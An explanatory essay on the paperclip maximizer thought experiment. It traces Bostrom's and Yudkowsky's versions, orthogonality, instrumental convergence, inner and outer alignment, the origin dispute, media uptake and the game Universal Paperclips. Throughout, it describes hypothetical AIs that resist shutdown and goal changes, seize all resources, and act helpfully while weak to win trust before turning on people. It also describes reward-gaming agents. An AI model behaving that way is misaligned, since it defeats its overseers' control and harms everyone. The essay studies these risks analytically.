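# How the paperclip maximizer and other cartoonish examples shaped perception of AI risk

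## What is the paperclip maximizer, and what argument does it illustrate?

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes so capable that nobody can stop it, and it turns the whole Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories, killing everyone. Along with Roko's basilisk, a story about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to build it, it became one of the best-known symbols of the idea that advanced AI could destroy humanity. People who hold that idea use the example to explain their reasoning, and critics often use it to make that reasoning look silly.

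The most cited version of the paperclip maximizer comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, though the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also has a claim to the image. The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it excelled only at chess. The scientific community can do things that no individual can, but it does not qualify either, because it is not a single mind that someone could have a conversation with.

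The paper first mentions paperclips in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies, under the point that artificial minds need not have human motives. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could plausibly serve humanity and have no desire to revolt, but that it was just as possible for one to have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making paperclips, and to resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter it. Three pages later, he used paperclips again in a passage about accidents. A well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He also described a less obvious failure, a "false utopia" that looks desirable at first but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

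Bostrom did not present any of this as a forecast. Near the start he warned that he had room only for "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas", which applies to the whole six-page paper. The conclusion is more optimistic than the example's later reputation suggests. Bostrom thought building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would probably minimize the overall risk to humanity, since it could help against other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

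### Goals, means and mistakes

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to a final one. The paperclip maximizer's final goal is to make paperclips, and its instrumental goals include getting steel and electricity and surviving. Bostrom (2012) used this distinction in *The Superintelligent Will*, which named the two ideas behind the example.

One idea the paperclip maximizer illustrates is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This is his answer to the common objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world would see that paperclips are pointless. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those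 that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and the thesis requires only that superb planners can have strange goals. Bostrom allowed marginal exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The other idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom discussed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He credited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with the pioneering work. *The Basic AI Drives*, which Omohundro posted in 2007 and published the next year, describes "drives" that would appear in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers took steps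 against them. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, he said that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being switched off, since it could not play chess while off, and would copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people have good reason to fill out tax returns but no drive to do so.

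A machine could end up with a goal like making paperclips if alignment fails. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend, and it can fail in two main ways.

Designers can give an AI a goal that does not express what they want, which is called a misspecified goal or outer alignment failure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, retells a small real case in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

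Even when designers specify the right goal, training can produce an agent with a different one, which is called a mislearned goal or inner alignment failure. The terms inner and outer alignment come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) collects examples of programs that competently pursue a goal that worked well in training but leads to bad results in new situations. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also picked up the goal of collecting keys. When it was put in a place full of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

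Bostrom's programmers, who make a big mistake in designing the goal system, fit the first description best. But the paperclip story works just as well if the machine mislearns its goal and nobody ever asked it for paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he intended this lesson, according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers.

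### The argument, premise by premise

The paperclip maximizer illustrates part of a longer argument that building superintelligence carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers divide up the argument differently, but a complete version needs roughly the following steps.

| | Premise | Does the paperclip example support it? |
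|---|---|---|
| 1 | People will build a superintelligent agent, perhaps soon. | No. The story begins after somebody has built one. |
| 2 | Such an agent could have almost any final goal, including one that people find worthless. | Yes, as a possibility. |
| 3 | The agent that people actually build is likely to have a goal that leaves out human welfare. | No. The story contains one such goal and gives no odds. |
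| 4 | For almost any final goal, it helps to have more resources, to survive and to keep the goal unchanged. | Yes. |
| 5 | The agent will pursue these means without limit, and people will be unable to stop it. | No. The story assumes both. |
| 6 | People consist of, and depend on, resources that the agent could use, so it could destroy them without any ill will. | Yes. |

The paperclip maximizer is best at showing that an AI can cause harm without malice. It has no attitude to people, unlike the dangerous machines in films, which usually hate or resent their makers. People die because their atoms, farmland and power stations have another use. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make the same point without paperclips in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The AIs in their scenarios have no malicious intent "like a fictional villain" and do damage while pursuing their goals.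 They compare this to humans driving other species to extinction without meaning to, which is better evidence than a thought experiment because it has actually happened.

The paperclip story doesn't address when superintelligence might arrive, so someone could accept all of it and still believe that superintelligence is a thousand years away. Bostrom did not use it to argue about timing. In 2003 he based his case for taking superintelligence seriously on the growth of computing power and on progress toward algorithms like those of the brain. He concluded only that nobody had good grounds for treating as negligible the chance that it would arrive within the lifetime of some people then alive.

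The step from "could have any goal" to "will probably have a bad one" is easier to miss. Bostrom noted in 2012 that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice. But the argument often relies on a stronger assumption. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) describes the classic reasoning as treating an AI's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. Whether that is a fair model depends on how engineers build the system. Today's language models learn from human writing, which is very different from drawing goals at random. Some critics reject orthogonality itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic", arguing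 that intelligence and values are not so independent of each other.

Thorstad's case against the argument rests on a similar gap at a later step, between three claims that tend to be grouped under the name "instrumental convergence." The first is that power is useful for many goals, the second is that many agents would therefore pursue it, and the third is that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The paperclip story makes the first claim vivid, but the third is built into the story, since its machine has only one goal, with no upper limit and nothing to weigh against it.

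The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's widely used version of the argument has six premises. They are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to build them, that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity, and that this outcome would be an existential catastrophe. The first three premises are about engineering and economics, and the paperclip maximizer is not evidence for them.

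### Why a paperclip-maker and a pi-calculator start the same way

Instrumental convergence is closer to a calculation about what helps achieve a goal, though it can sound like a psychological claim about greedy machines. Comparing two of Bostrom's imaginary goals, making paperclips and computing the digits of pi, shows why.

Suppose each project starts with one machine and has 100 days. A paperclip machine makes 1,000 clips a day, and a pi machine computes a billion digits a day. Either can instead build copies of itself, which doubles the number of machines every ten days. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

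| Days spent copying | Machines | Days left for work | Paperclips | Digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 billion |
| 10 | 2 | 90 | 180,000 | 180 billion |
| 50 | 32 | 50 | 1.6 million | 1.6 trillion |
| 80 | 256 | 20 | 5.12 million | 5.12 trillion |
| 90 | 512 | 10 | 5.12 million | 5.12 trillion |
| 100 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both projects do best by producing nothing for the first 80 days. The last two columns rise and fall together because the agent's goal cancels out of the comparison. An observer who didn't know which of the two agents was at work could still predict that it would start by acquiring metal, electricity and floor space for more machines. If the two shared a planet, they would compete for the same metal, although neither has any interest in what the other is making.

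The same table explains the resistance in Bostrom's first passage. If someone switches the paperclip project off on day 79, or reprograms it that day to make staples, it ends with no clips. An agent that ranks its options by how many clips they lead to will rank both at the bottom. Bostrom applied this reasoning to good goals too, arguing that a superintelligence that started out friendly would have the same reason to stay friendly.

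The result depends on certain conditions. If the machine has 15 days, it makes 15,000 clips by starting immediately, but only 10,000 if it first spends ten days building a copy. Bostrom noted in 2012 that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to gather resources efficiently or faces rivals of similar power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) used formal decision theory to examine the claim and found some truth in it, but perhaps limited use for prediction, because it is not always possible to say which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, a condition that the paperclip maximizer meets but very few other agents have met so far.

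### Exactly one million paperclips

An obvious fix is to give the machine a modest goal, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping. Bostrom considered this idea in a 2012 footnote, with a machine that has to make 32 paperclips, and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The writer Katja Grace used ten in *Superintelligence 12*, her notes for a reading group on the book. The number doesn't matter to the argument, which relies on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

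Say the outcome is worth 1 to the AI if exactly one million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. The AI makes the clips and counts them. It is almost sure it got the number right, but its sensors may be faulty or its memory corrupt, so it sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is wrong. It can now stop or recount. Suppose a recount would catch and correct half of all remaining errors.

- Stopping has an expected value of 1 − 0.000001 = 0.999999.
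- Recounting has an expected value of 1 − 0.0000005 = 0.9999995.

Recounting has the higher expected value by half a millionth, and an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value will act on any margin, however small. After the recount its doubt is one in two million, and another recount would gain a quarter of a millionth. If *p* is the remaining doubt, the next check is worth *p*/2, which is more than zero as long as *p* is. Bostrom claims that *p* never reaches zero, because a sensible reasoner never becomes completely certain of a fact about the outside world. When ordinary recounts no longer help, better sensors and bigger computers could still reduce the doubt slightly. In the version that AI Frontiers retells, the AI ends up converting the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

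The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that checking uses up nothing else the AI values. Suppose instead that each recount uses up something worth one ten-millionth on the same scale. The first recount gains five ten-millionths, the second two and a half, the third one and a quarter, and the fourth only about 0.6, so the AI recounts three times and then moves on to something else. Bostrom stated the condition in 2012: the agent keeps testing so long as no alternative action has a higher expected utility. His conclusion therefore holds for an agent with a single goal and no better action available, but it can fail once the agent has a second goal. A deadline also helps, because checking after midnight can't change whether the AI met an order for a million clips by midnight.

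Giving the AI a looser target may not prevent extreme behavior. John Danaher, a legal scholar who summarized Bostrom's book chapter by chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, considered an AI that needs only to be 95% sure of success. Bostrom's answer was that nothing guarantees it would reach 95% in a way that people find sensible. The AI could stop counting at 99.9999% or first cover a continent with counting equipment. Either would meet the goal, which gives the AI no reason to prefer the first. Danaher admitted that he did not know what to make of this. He was unsure how far-fetched a possibility must be before one may ignore it when the subject is a machine nobody has ever seen.

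### Why paperclips

According to the Alignment Forum's entry, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer and because paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

The second reason is clearer beside an example that lacks this advantage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumors to speed up its trials. The plan is horrifying, but a cure for cancer is worth a great deal, and a reader may start to wonder how many trials would be justified. An example about a weapon has the opposite problem, because the harm seems to come from the violent purpose and the remedy seems to be a kinder purpose. Nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, so if a machine that makes them destroys the world, the reader has to look for the cause in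 how it pursues its goal.

The paperclip maximizer is in this sense a stylized example, a case made deliberately simple or absurd to isolate one step of an argument, much as a physics problem leaves out friction. Because nobody would ever put a superintelligence in charge of making paperclips, the example works well as a thought experiment but is ridiculous as a prediction, and a newcomer can't tell from the story alone which one it is. The literal reading takes it as a prediction. Even a participant in a chapter-by-chapter discussion of Bostrom's book lost patience with it, writing in capital letters under Grace's notes, "Drop the paperclip maximizers already," and adding that they were fun to think about but "have little to do with how minds will eventually be designed".

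## Where did the example come from, and did its authors mean the same thing?

Stories about wishes that come true too literally are far older than computers. In Greek myth, King Midas asks for the power to turn whatever he touches into gold, and then his food turns to gold too. The young magician in Goethe's 1797 poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* enchants a broom to fetch water and can't remember the words that stop it, so the house floods. Midas asked for the wrong thing, while the apprentice asked for something sensible but couldn't stop the broom.

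The mathematician Norbert Wiener had the apprentice in mind when he wrote about automation in the journal *Science* in 1960. He warned that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene, so they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Fiction writers had already applied the idea to robots. Muehlhauser (2012) points to Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which machines that must obey people and guard them from harm end up interfering in every part of human life and lobotomizing anyone who resists.

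Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came closest to the paperclip story. A widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits him with suggesting that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers.

In each of these stories, somebody chooses the goal. Bostrom and Yudkowsky differ on whether somebody also chooses the paperclip maximizer's goal.

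### Who said it first

The earliest known written mention of a paperclip-making AI is in a message Yudkowsky sent on March 11, 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped technology would free people from their biological limits. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, have reprinted the passage. He was listing what hostile AIs would lack, and described them as having only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to people only because of their "full moral architectures". He did not explain the idea, as if his readers already knew it or needed no explanation.

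Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, that ran from July 28 to August 2, 2003. The paper is missing from an archived copy of his website from July 29 but appears in one from August 5.

Yudkowsky's message therefore came about four and a half months before Bostrom's talk, but that doesn't show he invented the example. Authors submit conference papers well before the conference, and Bostrom may have written his in the spring of 2003 or even in late 2002. He was also reading Yudkowsky at the time. His paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works, though it credits nobody for the paperclips, and in September he was the guest in a live chat for SL4, another mailing list that Yudkowsky had founded. The example could have started with either of them, or in a conversation that left no record. They could also have invented it separately, but it would be quite a coincidence for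 two people in so small a circle to choose paperclips within months of each other.

Yudkowsky thinks the idea was his, but he isn't sure. When the podcaster Sam Harris asked him in 2018 whether it came from Bostrom, he answered, "As far as I know, it's me," but added, "It could still be Bostrom." According to the transcript published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2018), where Yudkowsky worked, he had asked someone to search the archives of the mailing list where the idea probably began. In February 2023, he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message of his, probably on Extropians or SL4.

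A later search of both archives found no paperclips before March 2003, but this is weak evidence because the search could have missed earlier messages. It dated the first paperclip discussion on SL4 to June 2004, although Yudkowsky (2004) had written there in February of that year about minds that want only paperclips.

LessWrong's encyclopedia has changed its account of the paperclip maximizer's origin as the dispute has developed. Its entry first credited Bostrom, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and finally Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians.

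### Two authors, three stories

Bostrom blamed the programmers' mistake in designing the goal system, but he didn't say whether they wanted paperclips or something else. He ended the passage by advising people to be "careful about what we wish for", which is the moral of the Midas story.

Yudkowsky gave Harris a different account. He said he had been answering people who felt that humans shouldn't constrain beings smarter than themselves, because whatever those beings created would be worthwhile. He worried that an AI would end up with "a randomly rolled utility function" and that a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip would happen to satisfy it best. A utility function is a rule that scores possible outcomes, so the AI's preferences would be set as if by chance. The paperclip stood for anything that even someone with very broad sympathies would find worthless.

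The example involves molecules for a reason. Suppose training leaves an AI with the goal of earning one point for every copy of some pattern. While the AI is weak, it earns points in the ways its trainers expected. Once it controls a great deal of matter, it can earn more by making the smallest thing that still counts as a copy. If a one-gram copy and a billionth-of-a-gram copy each earn one point, making the smaller ones earns a billion times as many points from the same material. The AI would then fill space with tiny, identical objects that look useless to everyone else.

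The version most people know is a third one, in which the owners of a paperclip factory put an AI in charge and it follows orders until no planet is left. Yudkowsky complained to Harris that retelling had distorted his idea into this. He said the first AI with human-like general abilities will come from a research lab trying to build one, just as the first airplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap, and that the people in such labs are "not dumb enough" to tell their AI to make paperclips. But the factory also appears in Bostrom's own 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI that manages one has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

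| | Bostrom in 2003 | Yudkowsky's account in 2018 | The factory version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone want paperclips? | The paper leaves this open | No | Yes, the owners |
| What went wrong? | Programmers made a mistake in designing the goal system | Developers failed to give the AI the goal they had chosen | The AI carried out its order without limit |
| What are the "paperclips"? | Paperclips | Any worthless thing, such as a tiny molecular shape | Paperclips |
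| What would prevent it? | Choosing the top goal with great care | A reliable way to give an AI any chosen goal and make it last | A better order, or a limit on it |

### What each version implies for prevention

In 2003, Bostrom advised giving a superintelligence philanthropic values, with friendliness as its top goal. One danger he saw was that its builders would have it serve only a small group, such as themselves. Both the advice and the danger assume that builders can give the machine the goal they choose, and if they can, it matters a great deal who chooses it.

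In May 2003, Yudkowsky argued that choosing an AI's goal is easier than instilling it. He was replying to Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, who wanted governments to regulate the values of powerful AIs because he expected corporations to build theirs for profit and governments to build theirs for political and military power. Yudkowsky (2003) answered that people who fight over an AI's values are fighting over "who gets to commit suicide", since the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". He also doubted that officials could tell from an AI's design whether it was safe. In his view the most urgent task is technical, and a law that requires good values does little if nobody knows how to instill them.

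The two accounts also differ on whether a reviewer could find the bad goal. If programmers wrote it into the design, a careful reviewer could in principle find it there. If it formed during training, there may be no written goal to review, and good behavior is poor evidence of a good goal, because an AI with a strange goal may act just as its trainers hope while it is still weak.

The factory version suggests the much easier remedy of wording the order better. *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this is the wrong lesson, because the real difficulty is giving an AI the intended values at all. It predicts that even a precisely worded request for ten paperclips would end in a massacre.

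### The complaint of October 2022 and the squiggles

On October 27, 2022, Yudkowsky returned to the subject on Twitter. When someone set out the popular reading, he called it "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and said the lesson people drew from it was "false and not valuable". This puzzled at least one LessWrong user, who asked in January 2023 what was wrong with the paperclip story, since almost every introduction to AI risk seemed to use it that way. The user mentioned Bostrom's book, the blog Wait But Why, and educator Rob Miles's videos about an AI that collects stamps.

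One commenter explained what Yudkowsky had meant but defended a milder form of the popular lesson, that an AI which does exactly what people say will exploit any imprecision in their instructions. Another asked why someone who was trying to save the world and had a popular blog would let nearly everyone misread his best-known metaphor for a decade and then post an unclear tweet about it.

The charge is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky had complained publicly on Harris's podcast more than four years earlier, and again on Twitter in December 2018. But even the first of these complaints came about fifteen years after the 2003 message. The delay may be partly because he often used paperclips to make points that don't depend on where the AI's goal came from. For example, a summary of the case for AI risk that Econlib (2016) reproduced, apparently in Yudkowsky's words, uses the paperclip maximizer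 to explain why an AI could kill people without hating them. That explanation works equally well if a factory owner asked for the clips.

He did the same thing on the podcast, shortly after his complaint. He asked Harris to imagine that a being from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would become very good at making paperclips, and they would still grow food and do research. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake, he argued, could be just as capable. This argument for the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on how the machine got its goal.

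Apparently by April 2023, editors of the encyclopedia that LessWrong shares with the Alignment Forum had renamed its paperclip maximizer entry "Squiggle Maximizer" and changed the paperclips in the definition to "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". The new name is meant to stop readers from thinking of office supplies. As of April 5, 2023, however, the entry still gave the AI's utility function as "the number of paperclips".

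Some readers objected to the new name. One LessWrong commenter said the renaming "makes no sense" because the paperclip and squiggle stories are now two different ideas, and their shared origin doesn't oblige anyone to use the word in its original sense. Another thought the paperclip version was a good story for newcomers and asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles were a likelier outcome than paperclips. The new name has not replaced the old one even on LessWrong, where titles still mentioned paperclip maximizers in 2025.

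### Does the 2003 wording support Yudkowsky's account?

Some of the evidence fits his recollection that he was answering people who expected anything a superior intelligence made to be valuable. In his message of March 11, he wrote that the goal seems stupid only to minds with human morality.

Yudkowsky also wrote that spring about a trained goal going wrong, though without the paperclips. Hibbard had proposed training an AI to value human happiness as it shows in faces, voices and body language, with experts in human behavior supplying the judgments. On May 29, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a goal. The AI would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins. This is very close to what he later said the paperclips meant.

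Hibbard (2003) answered the next day that a truly intelligent machine would connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He wrote that the happiness in his wife's voice pleased him, and that it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He and Yudkowsky were still arguing in 2006, when Yudkowsky's example was molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) still denied that Yudkowsky had demonstrated a general problem.

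Other passages count against Yudkowsky's account, or at least don't support it. The March message mentions neither training nor molecules, and an AI "devoted to manufacturing" paperclips sounds like one that makes ordinary paperclips. In his first reply to Hibbard, on May 10, Yudkowsky wrote that the scary part was "someone getting the definitions *wrong*", which sounds like the mistake Bostrom's programmers make. In February 2004, he told another SL4 member that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process". This reads most naturally as a warning about a goal somebody has chosen, though a person could also build such a process by accident.

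His jokes from the period don't settle the matter either. In October 2003, Yudkowsky (2003) posted a *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table* for role-playing games, with 27 outcomes to roll for. In the first, an AI grants every spoken request literally, as a wish. In another, an AI fixes on some bizarre subculture and spreads it across all of human space. He evidently had both kinds of failure in mind, but he didn't use paperclips to illustrate either one.

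We also shouldn't expect the 2003 messages to fit categories that researchers named in 2019. The mannequins could illustrate a misspecified goal, if the experts' own standard would count a smiling doll as a happy person, or a mislearned goal, if the standard is sound but the AI learned to care only about the shape of a smile. Yudkowsky's objection applies in both cases, and in 2003 he had little reason to separate them.

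Yudkowsky seems to have already had the idea he later described, but no surviving message shows that he meant the paperclips to illustrate it. The message he offered $200 for could show this, since he remembers it as describing both the loss of control over an AI's goal and the tiny molecules shaped like paperclips, but nobody seems to have found it.

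## How did the paperclip become a joke, a game and a symbol?

The argument over what the paperclip example meant stayed on a few mailing lists and forums, but the example itself became much more widely known. Most outsiders probably came across it in a magazine article or a browser game, and later in essays about capitalism.

The first jokes about the paperclip maximizer were for people who already knew the argument. Around 2010, a LessWrong user named Clippy commented in character as a paperclip maximizer, judging human affairs by their effect on the number of paperclips. The name came from the cartoon paperclip in Microsoft Office that offered users help, often when they didn't want it.

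### The press picks it up

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. In August, the journalist Andrew Leonard wrote about "our weird robot apocalypse". On September 11, Chen (2014) opened *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* with the idea that a superintelligence that "just wants more paper clips" might kill humanity.

Chen got the main point across. People tend to picture a superintelligence as a clever math nerd, or to fear that a hostile group will program one to conquer the world, and Bostrom wanted to correct both ideas. But Chen described the danger as an agent that "lacks common sense" and summed up the story as "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race." Bostrom's machine could have common sense and still not care what people want. A reader who takes Chen's phrase literally will imagine a machine too stupid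 to outwit anyone and will reasonably find the story silly.

Four months later, *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) brought Bostrom's ideas to the large audience of the blog Wait But Why. Its main story follows the same plot as the paperclip maximizer, but with a robot arm whose job is to practice handwriting. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) counts Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among Bostrom's admirers.

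In 2016 *The Economist* ran an article about AI under the headline "Frankenstein's paperclips", a joke it could expect readers to understand at least in part. As the paperclip maximizer became better known, it also drew more mockery. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, is subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Cegłowski said that so many people took the scenario seriously that everyone else had to take those people seriously.

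Eventually a picture of paper clips was enough to suggest AI risk. Skeptic magazine called the paperclip maximizer the "paradigmatic example" of the AI threat. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay from the months after ChatGPT became popular, opens with a photograph of a heap of paper clips, although it argues that AI is unlikely to enslave anyone.

### A game about making paperclips

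On October 9, 2017, Frank Lantz, the director of New York University's Game Center, released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game. He had meant to spend a weekend on it to learn the programming language JavaScript, but it took nine months.

Frank Lantz's *Universal Paperclips* is a clicker, or incremental, game, in which the player clicks to earn something, spends it on upgrades that earn more, and then mostly waits. The genre began partly as satire. In 2010 the game scholar Ian Bogost made fun of Facebook games with *Cow Clicker*, which gave each player a cow to click on once every six hours. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, a history of Lantz's game, Lantz told Bogost how to make *Cow Clicker* more fun, and Bogost answered, "no, that's the point, Frank." More than 50,000 people played it in the first few months anyway.

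The first stage of *Universal Paperclips* looks like a game about a small business. Each click on a button makes one paperclip and uses an inch of wire. The player sets a price, sells the clips, and spends the money on wire, advertising and machines that make clips automatically. After 2,000 clips, the game displays a message about "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification", the first strong hint that the player is the AI. Its human supervisors allow it more computing power as their trust in it grows.

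The player earns Trust by hitting production targets and by doing people favors, such as curing male baldness for 20 points or bringing about world peace for 12. The player also trades stocks, buys out competitors, gives the supervisors large cash gifts and develops "HypnoDrones", which the game describes as flying brand ambassadors. The player releases them with one click and then reads that all of Earth's resources are available for making clips. Lantz had planned this turn from the beginning. In PCGamesInsider's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, he said that the AI would prove its loyalty with gifts such as a cure for cancer and then "instantly throw all of it under the bus".

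In the second stage money disappears, since the AI no longer needs customers. The player builds drones to gather matter and turn it into wire, factories to turn the wire into clips, and solar farms to power them. A counter of the remaining matter starts at about six octillion grams, roughly the mass of the Earth, and runs down. Building anything uses up paperclips, so the player has to give up clips now to have more later. A project to make paperclips and a project to calculate pi start the same way because both face this choice.

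The third stage moves into space. The player launches probes that copy themselves and divides a limited stock of Trust among abilities such as speed, exploration and self-replication. Each probe takes 100 quadrillion clips to make. The AI now has the problem its supervisors had with it, because some of its probes undergo "value drift", stop caring about paperclips and become enemies called Drifters. In one screen from the game's history, the probes have explored less than 0.01% of the universe, and about one in thirteen copies has already drifted.

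When the universe has almost run out of matter, the leader of the defeated Drifters offers to exile the AI to a new universe, where the game starts again with a small bonus. If the player refuses, the only matter left is the AI itself. The player takes apart the drones, the factories and finally the memory, then makes the last hundred or so clips by hand, using the button from the start of the game. The final count is 30 septendecillion clips, a 3 followed by 55 zeros.

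### What a player experiences and a reader doesn't

Lantz thought a game could teach the orthogonality thesis better than an essay. He said an addictive game lets people feel what it is like to be "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". Players know the paperclips are worthless but still plan cleverly to get more. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) argues that the computer and the player both become the paperclip maximizer, because the same rule binds both.

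The comparison is loose, though, because players make paperclips to have fun or see the ending, and they can quit when they get bored. Like Yudkowsky's example of people who make paperclips because a visitor pays for them, the game shows that an intelligent mind can pursue a pointless goal for a while, but not that it could want paperclips as a final goal.

Written versions of the story have to tell the reader that the AI doesn't hate people, but Universal Paperclips lets the player experience its indifference. Schmalzer points out that the screen displays only what matters to paperclip production. During the first stage, people appear as a percentage for public demand and a number for trust, and after the drones fly they don't appear at all. Players never see anyone die, and they may be so focused on wire that they don't notice for a while that they have killed everybody.

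The game also teaches some lessons that the usual retelling leaves out. A player cures cancer to get more processors, which makes it obvious why an AI with a bad goal might behave very well while people can still switch it off. The ending shows a limit of instrumental convergence, because self-preservation and gathering resources help the AI until the last step, when they hinder it. An essay in Vice compared taking the machine apart to "body horror" and described clicking through the last inches of wire with a churning stomach.

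Yudkowsky liked how the game shows an AI behaving once it has its goal. He told *Wired* that the game was good at making people understand something that is "very, very, very not human". A few months later, on Harris's podcast, he complained about the factory version of the story, which the game uses.

Other writers were less sure that the game teaches anything about intelligence. Pacific Standard's *Clicker Games, Capitalism, and the End of Work* describes clicker games as compelling in a purely mechanical way, because they work on the brain's reward system and offer little else. If that is right, Lantz's players are learning what compulsion feels like, but Bostrom's superintelligence isn't driven by that feeling.

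Reviews suggest that compulsion was a big part of the game's appeal. A Vice reviewer began by listing the "terrible mistakes" that had led to a night with the game, starting with taking a phone to bed. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* opens with a joke that readers can get without knowing any philosophy: "Hi! It looks like you're trying to enslave humanity..."

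The game reached far more people than a philosophy paper normally does. hotgameznews' *On mouse clicks and paperclips* (2018), a repost of an article from the gaming site Eurogamer, cites around 450,000 players at launch, most of whom finished, and over a million after five months. The history of the game puts the number at two million. A complete game takes about six hours, according to *Universal Paperclips Turns AI Doom Into a Meditation* (Warren, 2026), so anyone who finished it spent much longer with the paperclip maximizer than a reader of Bostrom's six-page paper.

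### The corporation as the maximizer

A player spends the first stage advertising, speculating and crushing competitors, so some reviewers understandably thought the game was about capitalism. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a review from November 2017, calls the thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation" and criticizes Bostrom for not looking harder at the economic system behind the race to build AI. When PCGamesInsider's interviewer suggested that the game was about consumerism, Lantz agreed that the theme was there but said he had no specific message.

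The game doesn't fit this interpretation perfectly. Money is only a means to an end in the game, and it disappears after the first stage. Rhizome's reviewer noticed that players have to train themselves early on to prefer making paperclips to making money.

In December 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang opened *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and improves itself until the whole world is strawberry fields (Chiang, 2017). He thought this fairly described how technology companies already want to behave, since they hope to grow exponentially and wipe out their competitors. He wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon, 2017).

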